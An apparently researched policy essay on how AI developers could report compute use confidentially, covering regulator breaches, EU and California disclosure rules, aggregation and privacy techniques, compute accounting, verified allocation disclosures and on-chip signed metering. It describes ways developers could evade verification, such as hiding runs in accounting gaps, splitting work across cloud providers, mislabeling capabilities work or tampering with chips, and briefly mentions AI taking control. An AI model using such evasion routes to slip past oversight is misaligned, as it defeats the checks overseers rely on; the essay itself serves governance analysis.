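Criminal penalties deter people who expect to be caught and punished, but they do not deter everyone. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax authority, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, which is longer than the maximum under the Trade Secrets Act, but by then newspapers and websites had been reporting on the records for years.

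Hackers have also stolen company data from regulators. In 2016 they broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings. The commission later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million by using the stolen material to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements. In 2020 hackers stole documents from the European Medicines Agency that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. Some appeared online a few weeks later, and the agency said that the thieves had altered part of the material. A company whose stolen documents are altered has to deal with false information about its product as well as the loss of real secrets.

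In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, disclosed that intruders had accessed its staff's emails, which included sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the access went back to 2023, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY afterward limited what they sent the regulator electronically. A breach can therefore make companies less willing to share information with the agency.

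The Commerce Department had its own breach in 2023, when hackers based in China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary. A year later, the department proposed that AI developers notify it by email of plans for their largest training runs. It did not specify how developers would submit the more detailed answers. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

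Confidential information could leak without an attacker if a company misnamed a file or redacted it poorly. In the same Federal Register notice, Commerce asked companies that commented on the proposal to start the names of confidential files with "BC". It would treat any file whose name began with neither "BC" nor "P" as public and post it online. It also advised them to print and scan their redacted comments, because readers can sometimes recover text from under a digital redaction.

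People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which is common in a field this small. A confidentiality law therefore has to work even when people move between governments, research groups and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists its contributors' new employers. One has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them has misused confidential information.

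The breaches show that legal secrecy alone is not enough to protect data from a foreign intelligence service, whose officers are unlikely ever to stand trial. None of the breaches involved AI compute logs, and they do not show that regulators are easier to steal from than AI developers. The most useful parts of Article 78 against such a service are the duties to request no more data than necessary and to delete it afterward. If an agency holds only a compute total and a short explanation of the method, a hacker who breaks in cannot take the training code. The case for relying on the law is therefore reasonable for totals but poor for code, weights and records of current experiments.

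CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to adopt a detailed cybersecurity provision. The final regulation applies Article 78's general duties to outside experts and requires the Commission to assess their security before appointing them, but it sets no detailed standard for the Commission's own systems. CCIA Europe's members would benefit from less scrutiny, so its complaints about the breadth of the Commission's access deserve some skepticism. But its point about security seems right, because the Commission may request model weights, and a developer could not make stolen weights secret again.

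### The complaint that too much stays secret

Other critics think the law protects companies too well. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance because authorities may disclose information only where this is "strictly necessary", a term the act does not define, while a company can often block access merely by claiming that something is a trade secret.

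Article 78 applies the "strictly necessary" test to the data authorities may request, not to what they may disclose, so the first part of this argument does not fit its wording. The European Commission has partly answered the second part since the post appeared. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can now make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document and provide a version that others may read. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules do not cover documentation that the AI Office collects outside such proceedings.

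The complaint is stronger in the United States. After *Argus Leader*, a company can keep a figure secret largely because it has always kept it secret, even if publication would do the company little harm. Under SB 53, the developer makes its own redactions, and the state does not automatically receive an unredacted copy to check them against. *Trust but Verify* describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while giving public bodies the power to check it, and warns that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

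Secrecy can also hide a regulator's own failures. If an agency knew that a developer had crossed a compute threshold and did nothing, a rule that kept every filing confidential would keep voters from finding out. Outsiders can compare the EU's list of models with their own estimates and ask why a model is missing. The 2024 Commerce proposal would not have given them such a list, although Commerce could have published one without releasing the companies' answers.

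## Aggregate reports and the choice of how much detail to give

Besides relying on the law, a developer can protect a log by sharing less of it. An aggregate report gives totals or shares and leaves out individual jobs. Its designer has to choose a unit (FLOP, chip-hours, megawatt-hours or a percentage), a time period, a scope such as a building, a company or a country, and categories of work, such as training, customer service and research.

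The choice of reporting period and unit can hide important information. If the 33-day run begins in the middle of a month, two monthly reports will each contain about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither will show that the run crossed the EU threshold. Percentages, which some AI companies used in their 2026 disclosures, hide scale. A company that uses 60% of its compute for training might own a thousand chips or a million.

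### One month at three levels of detail

Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips in Texas for the 33-day run, 8,000 in Ohio for serving customers, and 4,000 in Iowa for experiments. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reporting month last 33 days. The 28,000 chips provide 22.2 million chip-hours in that time, and the developer reports using 21.5 million.

| Report | Contents | What a verifier can check | What a competitor can infer |
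|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 21.5 million chip-hours | Whether the figure fits the known chips, and whether any run could have passed 10^26 FLOP | Roughly how many chips the company has |
| Totals per cluster | Texas 12.5 million, Ohio 6 million, Iowa 3 million | Each figure against that site's chips and electricity use | That Texas probably hosted one large run, and about how much compute it took |
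| Totals per job | Texas: one job of 12.5 million. Ohio: one service of 6 million. Iowa: 40 jobs of 20,000, five of 200,000, one of 1.2 million | Which jobs crossed a threshold, once utilization is known | That an idea tested in Iowa worked well enough to scale up |

At the chips' 16-bit peak speed, 21.5 million chip-hours amount to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The company total therefore rules out a 16-bit run above California's threshold within that month, but not an 8-bit one. It is almost no help in determining whether a run exceeded the EU's threshold.

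Totals per cluster narrow down where a single run above 10^25 FLOP could have taken place. Such a run would need average utilization of only 22% in Texas, but 46% in Ohio and 93% in Iowa, and 93% is implausible for training. The verifier still can't tell whether the Texas cluster trained one model or two, or whether one run used chips at several sites. A competitor couldn't tell either, but would probably guess correctly that a cluster kept full for a month was training one large model.

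Totals per job are the most direct way to check whether a run crossed the threshold, provided the developer has not split one run into two entries, but they also reveal the sequence of experiments in Iowa. A compromise would be to list only training jobs above, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP and combine everything else into one remainder. The report would then show the Texas run and 9 million other chip-hours, without revealing Iowa's experiments. However, 9 million chip-hours at 40% utilization come to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that wanted to cheat could hide another run above the EU threshold in the remainder.

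### Subtracting one total from another

A total that looks harmless by itself can reveal a secret when someone compares it with another. Suppose the developer publishes its total of 21.5 million chip-hours, and the cloud company that hosts its computing in Ohio and Iowa separately publishes 9 million for this customer. Subtracting one from the other, which statisticians call differencing, gives 12.5 million for Texas. Differencing works whenever two totals overlap and the part they don't share is small enough to be revealing.

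The two totals may come from the same source at different times. If a developer corrects last month's report because it left out one job, the difference between the two versions is that job's contribution. Subtracting one month's year-to-date figure from the next month's gives the later month's total. Each company can also subtract its own contribution from an industry total, so if there are only two companies, each learns the other's exact figure.

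To judge whether a table is safe to publish, an agency has to check it against everything already published, including figures from cloud companies, electricity suppliers and other regulators. Even then, it can't foresee what they will publish next.

### Rounding, delay, suppression and noise

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by four methods.

Rounding hides the exact difference between two totals. If both totals above were rounded to the nearest 5 million, a reader would see 20 and 10 million and could tell only that Texas used somewhere between 5 and 15 million. Rounding also makes the regulator's own check less precise, unless the edges of the bands match the legal thresholds. If a report gives the range "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP", the regulator can tell which duties apply without a competitor learning much more than that.

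Delaying publication gives information time to lose its value. A year would probably be long enough for a model's size, but the EU requires notification within two weeks, so only the public version of a report can wait that long.

Suppression means leaving out a figure, or cell, to which too few companies contributed. Leaving out one cell is rarely enough. If the table shows the company total and the figures for Ohio and Iowa but leaves Texas blank, any reader can find the Texas figure by subtraction, so the office has to remove a second cell as well. Many offices require at least three contributors, because with three no single contributor can work out another's exact figure. That rule fails when one company dominates. Suppose five companies use 80, 12, 5, 2 and 1 million chip-hours, 100 million in all. The second-largest company can subtract its own 12 million from the total and learn that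 the largest used at most 88 million, which is only 10% above the actual figure.

Differential privacy adds random noise and gives a mathematical guarantee. Take any two sets of data that are identical except that one of them leaves out a single contributor. A procedure is ε-differentially private if the probability of any published result differs between the two by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so the result gives a reader only weak evidence about whether any particular contributor was included. The standard way to achieve this for a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose average error is

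average error = Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that one contributor could change the total. In a count of a million people each person changes the total by one, so with ε = 1 the average error is one person in a million. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census.

For the five companies, however, Δ has to be at least 80 million, because the largest company contributes that much. With ε = 1, the average error is then 80 million on a true total of 100 million, and the published figure would be negative about one time in seven. Reducing the average error to 2 million would make the total useful again, but it would require raising ε to 40, which would give no protection in practice. The second-largest company could subtract its 12 million and get nearly the same answer as before. Monthly reports weaken the guarantee further, since the values of ε add up when the same companies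 contribute each time.

Adding random noise to a large total hides the small jobs within it. An average error of 200,000 chip-hours, about 1% of the company's 21.5 million total, is enough to hide any one of Iowa's 200,000-chip-hour experiments. The regulator should add this noise after checking the true figure. If the developer added it, nobody could tell a random error from a false report.

### The EU's data-center database

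The EU already collects confidential figures from individual data centers and publishes only aggregates, though it does this for energy policy, not AI. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report yearly figures, including energy use, water use, floor area and data traffic. A European cluster similar to the one in Texas, whose 16,000 chips would draw roughly 20 megawatts, would fall into the top size class, which starts at 10 megawatts.

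The Commission can read every entry, and national governments can read entries from their own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public gets the number of reporting data centers, their distribution by size, and total power capacity, energy use and water use for each country and for the EU, along with averages of four efficiency measures.

Averages for a type or size of data center appear only if at least three sites fall into that category, but the regulation sets no minimum for national totals. If only one data center in a country reported, the national total would be that site's figure. If a second joined the next year, subtracting the first year's total from the new one would give a fair estimate of the second site's use. The averages are also weighted by energy consumption, so a site that uses 90% of the energy in its category largely determines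 the average even if the category has two other sites.

When reports are aggregated into a national total, outsiders also can't tell which operators failed to report. The Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* puts participation in the first round at around 36%, although reporting was compulsory.

The confidentiality clause is now politically disputed. Schmidt and Joyner reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured it. The Commission denied copying their wording (AFP, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*, 2026). Journalists then requested the site figures in all 27 member states (Lighthouse Reports, *Data Centre Silence*, 2026). Their organization has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

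In September 2026 the Commission published a further regulation, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, that would give each site a public label, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). A July draft grades sites from A to G on two ratios, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). One ratio divides a site's total energy use by the energy its computing equipment uses, and a result of 1.15 or less earns an A. A 5-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt site can both get that grade, so the ratio protects commercial information about scale. However, Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that people living nearby need the actual figures for water and electricity.

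Outsiders have meanwhile made their own estimates. Schmidt and Joyner's *Revealed* (2026), published in December, estimates energy use, water use and emissions for thousands of individual facilities. Journalists and their partners examined about 2,900 active and planned data centers, using planning documents, satellite images, operators' statements and commercial data. Such estimates are less precise than meter readings, but aggregation evidently can't hide much about a large building that anyone can photograph from above. Outsiders have no comparable evidence of how the building's chip-hours are divided among jobs, so aggregate reporting should protect that information better.

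### Adding up figures that nobody sees

In the EU scheme, the Commission still holds every site's figures. With secure multi-party computation, no central body needs to see them. This family of cryptographic methods lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another.

The method for computing a total is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose companies A, B and C use 60, 30 and 10 million chip-hours. Each company splits its figure into three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the figure when only the last three digits of the sum are kept. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two companies.

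| Company | Secret figure | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 412 | 873 | 775 |
| B | 30 | 205 | 640 | 185 |
| C | 10 | 951 | 338 | 721 |
| Sum, last three digits | 100 | 568 | 851 | 681 |

Each company adds the shares it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums, 568, 851 and 681, add up to 2,100, and the last three digits give the total of 100 million. B has seen one share of A's figure, 873, but that share is a random number, so B learns nothing about the figure from it.

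Employers in the Boston area have used this kind of computation to study pay gaps. Researchers at Boston University built a system for the Boston Women's Workforce Council in which each employer masked its payroll figures with random numbers. The university received the masked figures, and the council could unlock the masks. Together they could calculate the totals, but neither could read an employer's data alone. More than a hundred employers took part in the 2017 round. Adding up a few numbers per AI company would be a much smaller computation.

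The method keeps each company's input secret, but the published total still reveals some information. B can subtract its own 30 from the total of 100 to get the combined figure for A and C, and if A and B cooperate, they can work out C's figure. The companies could reveal less by calculating only whether the industry had exceeded a cap. The cryptography also doesn't stop a company from entering a false number, and nobody can look through the inputs afterward for one that seems wrong, so the figures would need a separate check before they were entered.

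### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is one such check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it in three steps. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips do, the verifier tests whether the registry is correct, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The verifier first needs to know how much computation was possible. Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate this. The theoretical method multiplies the chips' peak speed by the hours available and an assumed utilization, and requires little more than billing records. The empirical method uses measurements such as utilization counters. Both give an upper limit for any single job, since some of the operations may belong to other work.

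The developer with 28,000 chips has a gap of 0.7 million chip-hours between available and declared time. At 40% utilization, that is enough for 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, so nobody could have hidden a whole 10^25 FLOP run in that month's gap. But ten such months would be enough, so the verifier has to carry the unexplained hours forward from one report to the next.

Accounting becomes less precise as companies grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. In a month, 1% of those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a 1% gap in the accounting leaves room for a run above the EU threshold. Few operators could account for 99% of their chip time without listing maintenance, failures and idle periods.

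A developer could also avoid a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several cloud companies, which Heim and colleagues compare to splitting a bank transfer to stay under a reporting limit. They suggest that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer using enough chips for a very large run stands out even if it leaves the provider before its total reaches the threshold.

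Even a complete list of chip-hours leaves the number of operations uncertain. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chips discard these results and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, training takes eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of the six in the usual rule of thumb. A run estimated at 10^25 FLOP by that rule then takes 1.33 × 10^25. Steps repeated after hardware failures, and operations not counted in the rule of thumb, could add another eighth and bring the total to 1.5 × 10^25.

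A verifier who compares the counters with the declaration would find 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. The developer might have used them to recompute intermediate results, or it might have stored those results after all and used the spare capacity to train something else. The totals are the same in both cases, so the verifier would need the training settings, and some evidence that the chips followed them, to tell which happened.

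Two honest, careful developers could also place the same run on different sides of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, unless the rule states whether repeated operations count. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb comes to 1.07 × 10^25 if the chips repeat every forward pass and the counters include the repetition.

### Whether totals say enough

In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to guard against covert AI development or deployment. The draft concerns an agreement between rival states such as the US and China. Its sample rules would allow only approved models to run, even inside a company, and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns and fraud.

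Totals are nearly useless for enforcing rules about what a model may be used for. A million chip-hours of inference look the same in an aggregate report whether an approved model was answering customers or running an influence campaign. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, and therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. But Cankaya also asks readers of the draft whether this is "trying too much".

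A compute threshold is a different kind of rule, because it concerns an amount. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can help check compliance with a threshold mostly by using records they already keep. A national regulator can then use its legal powers to investigate a developer whose figures look odd, and can listen to the developer's employees. The developer also acts without its government's help, whereas Cankaya assumes that the government and all its domestic companies may cheat together. Scher and Thiergart think many of the mechanisms for treaties would also work for domestic rules, but leave a separate analysis of less capable opponents to future work.

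The consequences of an error also differ. If the EU overlooks a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP, a developer may escape some duties until someone notices, whereas a state that overlooks a rival's secret project may permanently lose a strategic advantage. Aggregate reports seem good enough for the EU's case, at least for deciding whom to question. They would be less adequate if domestic law began to regulate what models do inside companies, because a ban on using an untested model internally is no easier to check from a compute total than a treaty is.

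## Published breakdowns of how companies use their compute

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development. The think tank IFP called the term vague enough to cover many policies. Most would require some idea of how much compute each company uses to improve its models, as opposed to serving customers or studying safety. A published breakdown of compute by purpose could provide this without listing individual jobs.

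### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

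From July 13 to July 20, safety research received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic considers this estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities. The estimate also leaves out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety.

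News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, refers to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of all R&D compute. IT之家 reports that safety research made up about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. If IT之家 is right, the safety share of AI-driven work was twice that of R&D as a whole, and the figure doesn't show how much compute AI-driven work used. A regulator comparing several companies would need a clear statement of what each percentage is a percentage of.

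Even 6% can be a lot of compute. If half of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100 equivalents were doing R&D, safety research would occupy about 36,000 of them, more than twice as many chips as the 33-day run used. In a week at 40% utilization, those 36,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU threshold. A single week may also not be typical. If a large training run had ended on July 12, the safety share would have risen even if safety researchers had used no more compute than before.

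Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes and says that comparisons between laboratories would need common methods and independent verification. It plans to have outside evaluators check such figures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

### What is known about other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown. The loss curve that OpenAI released in November measures the result of training, not how the company divides its chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make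 its models considerably more capable without changing their pretraining loss.

Epoch AI's outside estimates of compute use at five large developers cover both R&D and inference, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI has also broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs, though for Anthropic it relied on press reports and could not separate out staff. Financial data of this kind can't show which R&D jobs were safety research.

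### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed proposal for regular reports comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. In November 2026, two of its researchers, Dean and Larsen, set out a system of verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD).

Each company would first build a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry would record chip-hours, chip type and a time window, along with other fields that depend on the kind of work.

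| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the company records |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An access key | The same, plus any R&D jobs launched |
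| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and which workloads it monitors |

Some customers have an agreement that the company will not retain their prompts and answers. The database would hold token counts for their requests but no transcripts. The links between jobs matter because one agent can start many others. A reviewer could follow these links from a supposed safety project to a series of training experiments that it launched.

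The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and everything else. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle because of spare chips, downtime or racks not yet in use.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 4% to other R&D, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds into training, so they add it to capabilities R&D for a total of 66%.

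The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. The report would not have to include names, code, datasets, account identifiers or transcripts. The auditor would verify the report, and would presumably need an R&D job's code, data and links to other jobs to check how the company had classified it.

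Choosing the described projects only from the non-capabilities category protects most of the information a competitor wants. It also discourages cheating, since a company that hid a capabilities project in that category might have to describe it in public. If 10% of the compute in the category were mislabeled, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time. If 2% were mislabeled, the chance in any one report would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognize from the company's own description that the project was mislabeled.

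If reports came out every two weeks, a competitor could compare successive ones and guess from a jump in the capabilities share when a large run had started. The competitor would not learn the model's size or which experiments came before it.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports in a form that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation. They think executives facing such penalties would check the figures carefully internally, though an executive could still lie or a group of employees could deceive the leadership.

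### Where the errors come from

The ratio used to convert between chips can change the breakdown. Suppose a company uses H100s for 100,000 hours to serve customers and a newer chip for 100,000 hours to do R&D. If it counts the newer chip as two H100s, R&D accounts for 67% of its compute. If it counts the chip as four, perhaps because it uses the chip's speed in a less precise number format, the share is 80%. Publishing the ratios lets readers see which one the company chose, but they can't redo the calculation without knowing how many hours each type of chip was used for each kind of work.

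Other errors come from work that never enters the database and from jobs in the wrong category. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, likewise divides the auditor's task into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and checking that there is no hidden compute elsewhere, which calls for compute accounting.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They are particularly worried that companies would use outside companies' compute or mislabel capabilities work. Both can happen without deliberate deception when staff are under pressure to meet a target. They therefore suggest that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

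Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong incentives to cheat. No company is known to have run such a system, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, such a report could confirm a cut in capabilities work from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown. It could not reliably confirm the example's 4% for other R&D. It would also be of little use for checking a compute threshold, because at a company of Anthropic's size, a training run above the EU's limit could fit within even a 1% gap.

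### What counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. But they define non-capabilities R&D as work with minimal effects on capabilities, so work with a small positive effect could fit both definitions.

The largest job at the Iowa cluster used 1.2 million of the developer's 21.5 million chip-hours. Suppose its purpose was to train a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and the model also became slightly better at programming because it stopped guessing. The job would be capabilities work under the "any positive effect" wording, but could count as other R&D under the "minimal" wording.

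If all the other work in Texas and Iowa improves capabilities, the first wording gives a capabilities share of 72% and the second about 67%. That gap is nearly as large as the margin of error Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with stronger auditing, even though nobody has hidden or misreported anything. The effect on a safety figure like Anthropic's would be greater. Anthropic's rule excludes work with both benefits, so this developer would report that 0% of its R&D compute went to safety, compared with 8% under the looser wording.

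Dean and Larsen argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the non-capabilities category for work that greatly improves their models. Their argument seems right for spotting large changes over time at one company, but less convincing for comparing companies or for enforcing a cap when a company is close to it.

An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tries to avoid the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. It would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, perhaps 5% at first and later 25%, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

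Publication would reduce confidentiality and possibly the quality of the research. The group acknowledges that companies might avoid using their best algorithms in safety experiments if the code would become public. It would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Alternatively, it suggests letting auditors check internal safety work and estimate how much the company would gain from using the results in its main models. This would keep the code private but would again require a difficult judgment about capabilities.

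### Why the authors consider the reports necessary

A plan to slow AI development can limit an input, such as compute or the use of AI researchers, or it can require safeguards. Either way, a company could comply on the chips that auditors can see and break the rule on others. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every plan short of shutting down the chips needs verified information about how companies use their compute.

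One such plan would make a company wait some months before using a new model internally. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, that all the company's chips were accounted for, and that no outside customer was using the model to do the company's research and passing back the results.

Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs is not enough. If researchers keep improving algorithms during the delay, the unused improvements build up into a "software overhang". Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and a rival could steal the improvements before then. Preventing the overhang would also require limiting compute for small experiments, which a compute threshold on individual runs wouldn't cover.

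The argument is persuasive for any rule about how a company uses its chips, but weaker for publication. Lifland accepts that the verification matters more than the public report. A company could give its breakdown to an auditor who told the regulator only whether it complied. Publication, however, would let competitors and voters see for themselves that a company was slowing down, and Dean and Larsen hope this would encourage others to follow.

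### Objections to the reports and to slowing down

The administrative cost would depend largely on how much of the classification companies can automate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, so people could check only a tiny sample of them. Using AI to classify the rest would be cheaper, but the auditor would also have to test the classifier.

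A cap on capabilities work could have much larger downsides than the reports. IFP warns that slower progress could delay economic growth and new treatments for disease. IFP would restrict only automated research activities that pass a threshold for severe risk, and would move the compute to safety work, customers or new applications. Serving more customers would at least bring in revenue. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

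Companies could also find ways around a cap. The AI Futures Project notes that an outside company could generate training data with a developer's public model and send the data back, so the work would look like ordinary customer use. It suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A developer could still stockpile data before a pause and use it afterward.

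It is also uncertain how much a cap would slow progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more weight to compute. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50% after accounting for the growth in R&D compute, and so favors limits on that compute. The argument uses a simple model of research:

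software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labor stayed the same, cutting R&D compute from 64% of the total to 15% would roughly halve the rate of progress. The actual slowdown could be larger, because AI systems that do research run on the same chips and a cap would limit them too.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use it to agree on more lasting rules. The AI Futures Project adds that most of the delay from a constant cap would come while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less valuable. Companies could publish breakdowns without accepting a cap. IFP has doubts about slowing down, but it also recommends that companies disclose more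 about how they automate their research.

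## Summaries computed on the chip or measured beside it

In an aggregate report, the developer adds up its own records, and the verifier has to trust the result or inspect the records. With an on-chip summary, the chip itself computes and signs a short statement about a workload, so the detailed record never leaves the chip. The developer can withhold the statement but can't change it if the hardware is secure. A verifier that doesn't trust the chip could instead put a sensor beside it and judge the workload from the electricity the chip uses.

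### From counters to a signed statement

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could measure and summarize its own workload. A security module on the chip first generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, and the chip's owner gives the public key to the verifier. Meters measure clock cycles, operations, memory use or data traffic while the chip runs. At the end of a reporting period, firmware (low-level software built into the chip) reduces the readings to a total or a label such as "training", ideally inside a trusted execution environment. The module signs the result, the chip's serial number and the time. The chip then erases the detailed readings or stores them where nobody outside can read them.

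The serial number stops a developer from submitting an idle chip's statement in place of a busy one's, and the time stops it from reusing an old statement. The chip could also number its statements with a counter that only increases. A developer that withheld the statement for a busy week would have to explain the missing number.

### What 16,000 statements would show

At the end of the 33-day run, each chip would report about 1.1 × 10^21 operations and the label "training". Adding up the 16,000 figures gives 1.8 × 10^25, so the verifier knows, without guessing the utilization, that the cluster did enough work to cross the EU threshold. The statements would take up a few megabytes, whereas a full log of the counters would contain 400 billion readings. They would not include the number of parameters, the batch size or the names of any experiments.

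They also would not show whether the cluster trained one model or two. For that, each statement would have to record which other chips its chip had exchanged data with, or the hardware would have to limit those connections. O'Gara and colleagues describe two kinds of limit. Chips could come in fixed groups whose members connect at high speed only to one another, or each chip could check its neighbors' cryptographic identities and refuse connections above an agreed number. A developer might get around either limit by tampering with a few devices and using them to carry averaged updates between supposedly separate clusters.

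A single chip does only about a nine-thousandth of the work needed to reach the threshold, so someone also has to add up the chips' totals. If the verifier adds them, it learns the exact total and the number of chips, which help in guessing the model's size. A secured device in the data center could instead check all the signatures and issue one statement that the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Shorter reporting periods reveal more. Daily statements would show each interruption and restart, and hourly ones might show the trial runs beforehand.

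A signature also doesn't settle whether repeated operations count toward the threshold. With every forward pass repeated, honest counters would show 2.4 × 10^25.

### The main designs

| Design | What leaves the machine | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metering | A count of operations | Protected counters and a signing key on the chip |
| Workload classification | A label such as "training" | The same, plus a classifier that the owner can't replace |
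| Trusted execution environment | An answer about code or data, such as whether a safety test ran | Protection that covers many chips at once |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Whatever the agreed rules call for | A separate processor in a tamper-resistant case |
| External sensor | A label or an alarm | Physical access to the power supply |

Developers could answer the most detailed questions by using a trusted execution environment. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could use one to prove that it had not used a particular dataset, without showing the data to anyone. In a large run, though, only some chips handle the training text directly, and combining evidence from thousands of chips is still an open research problem.

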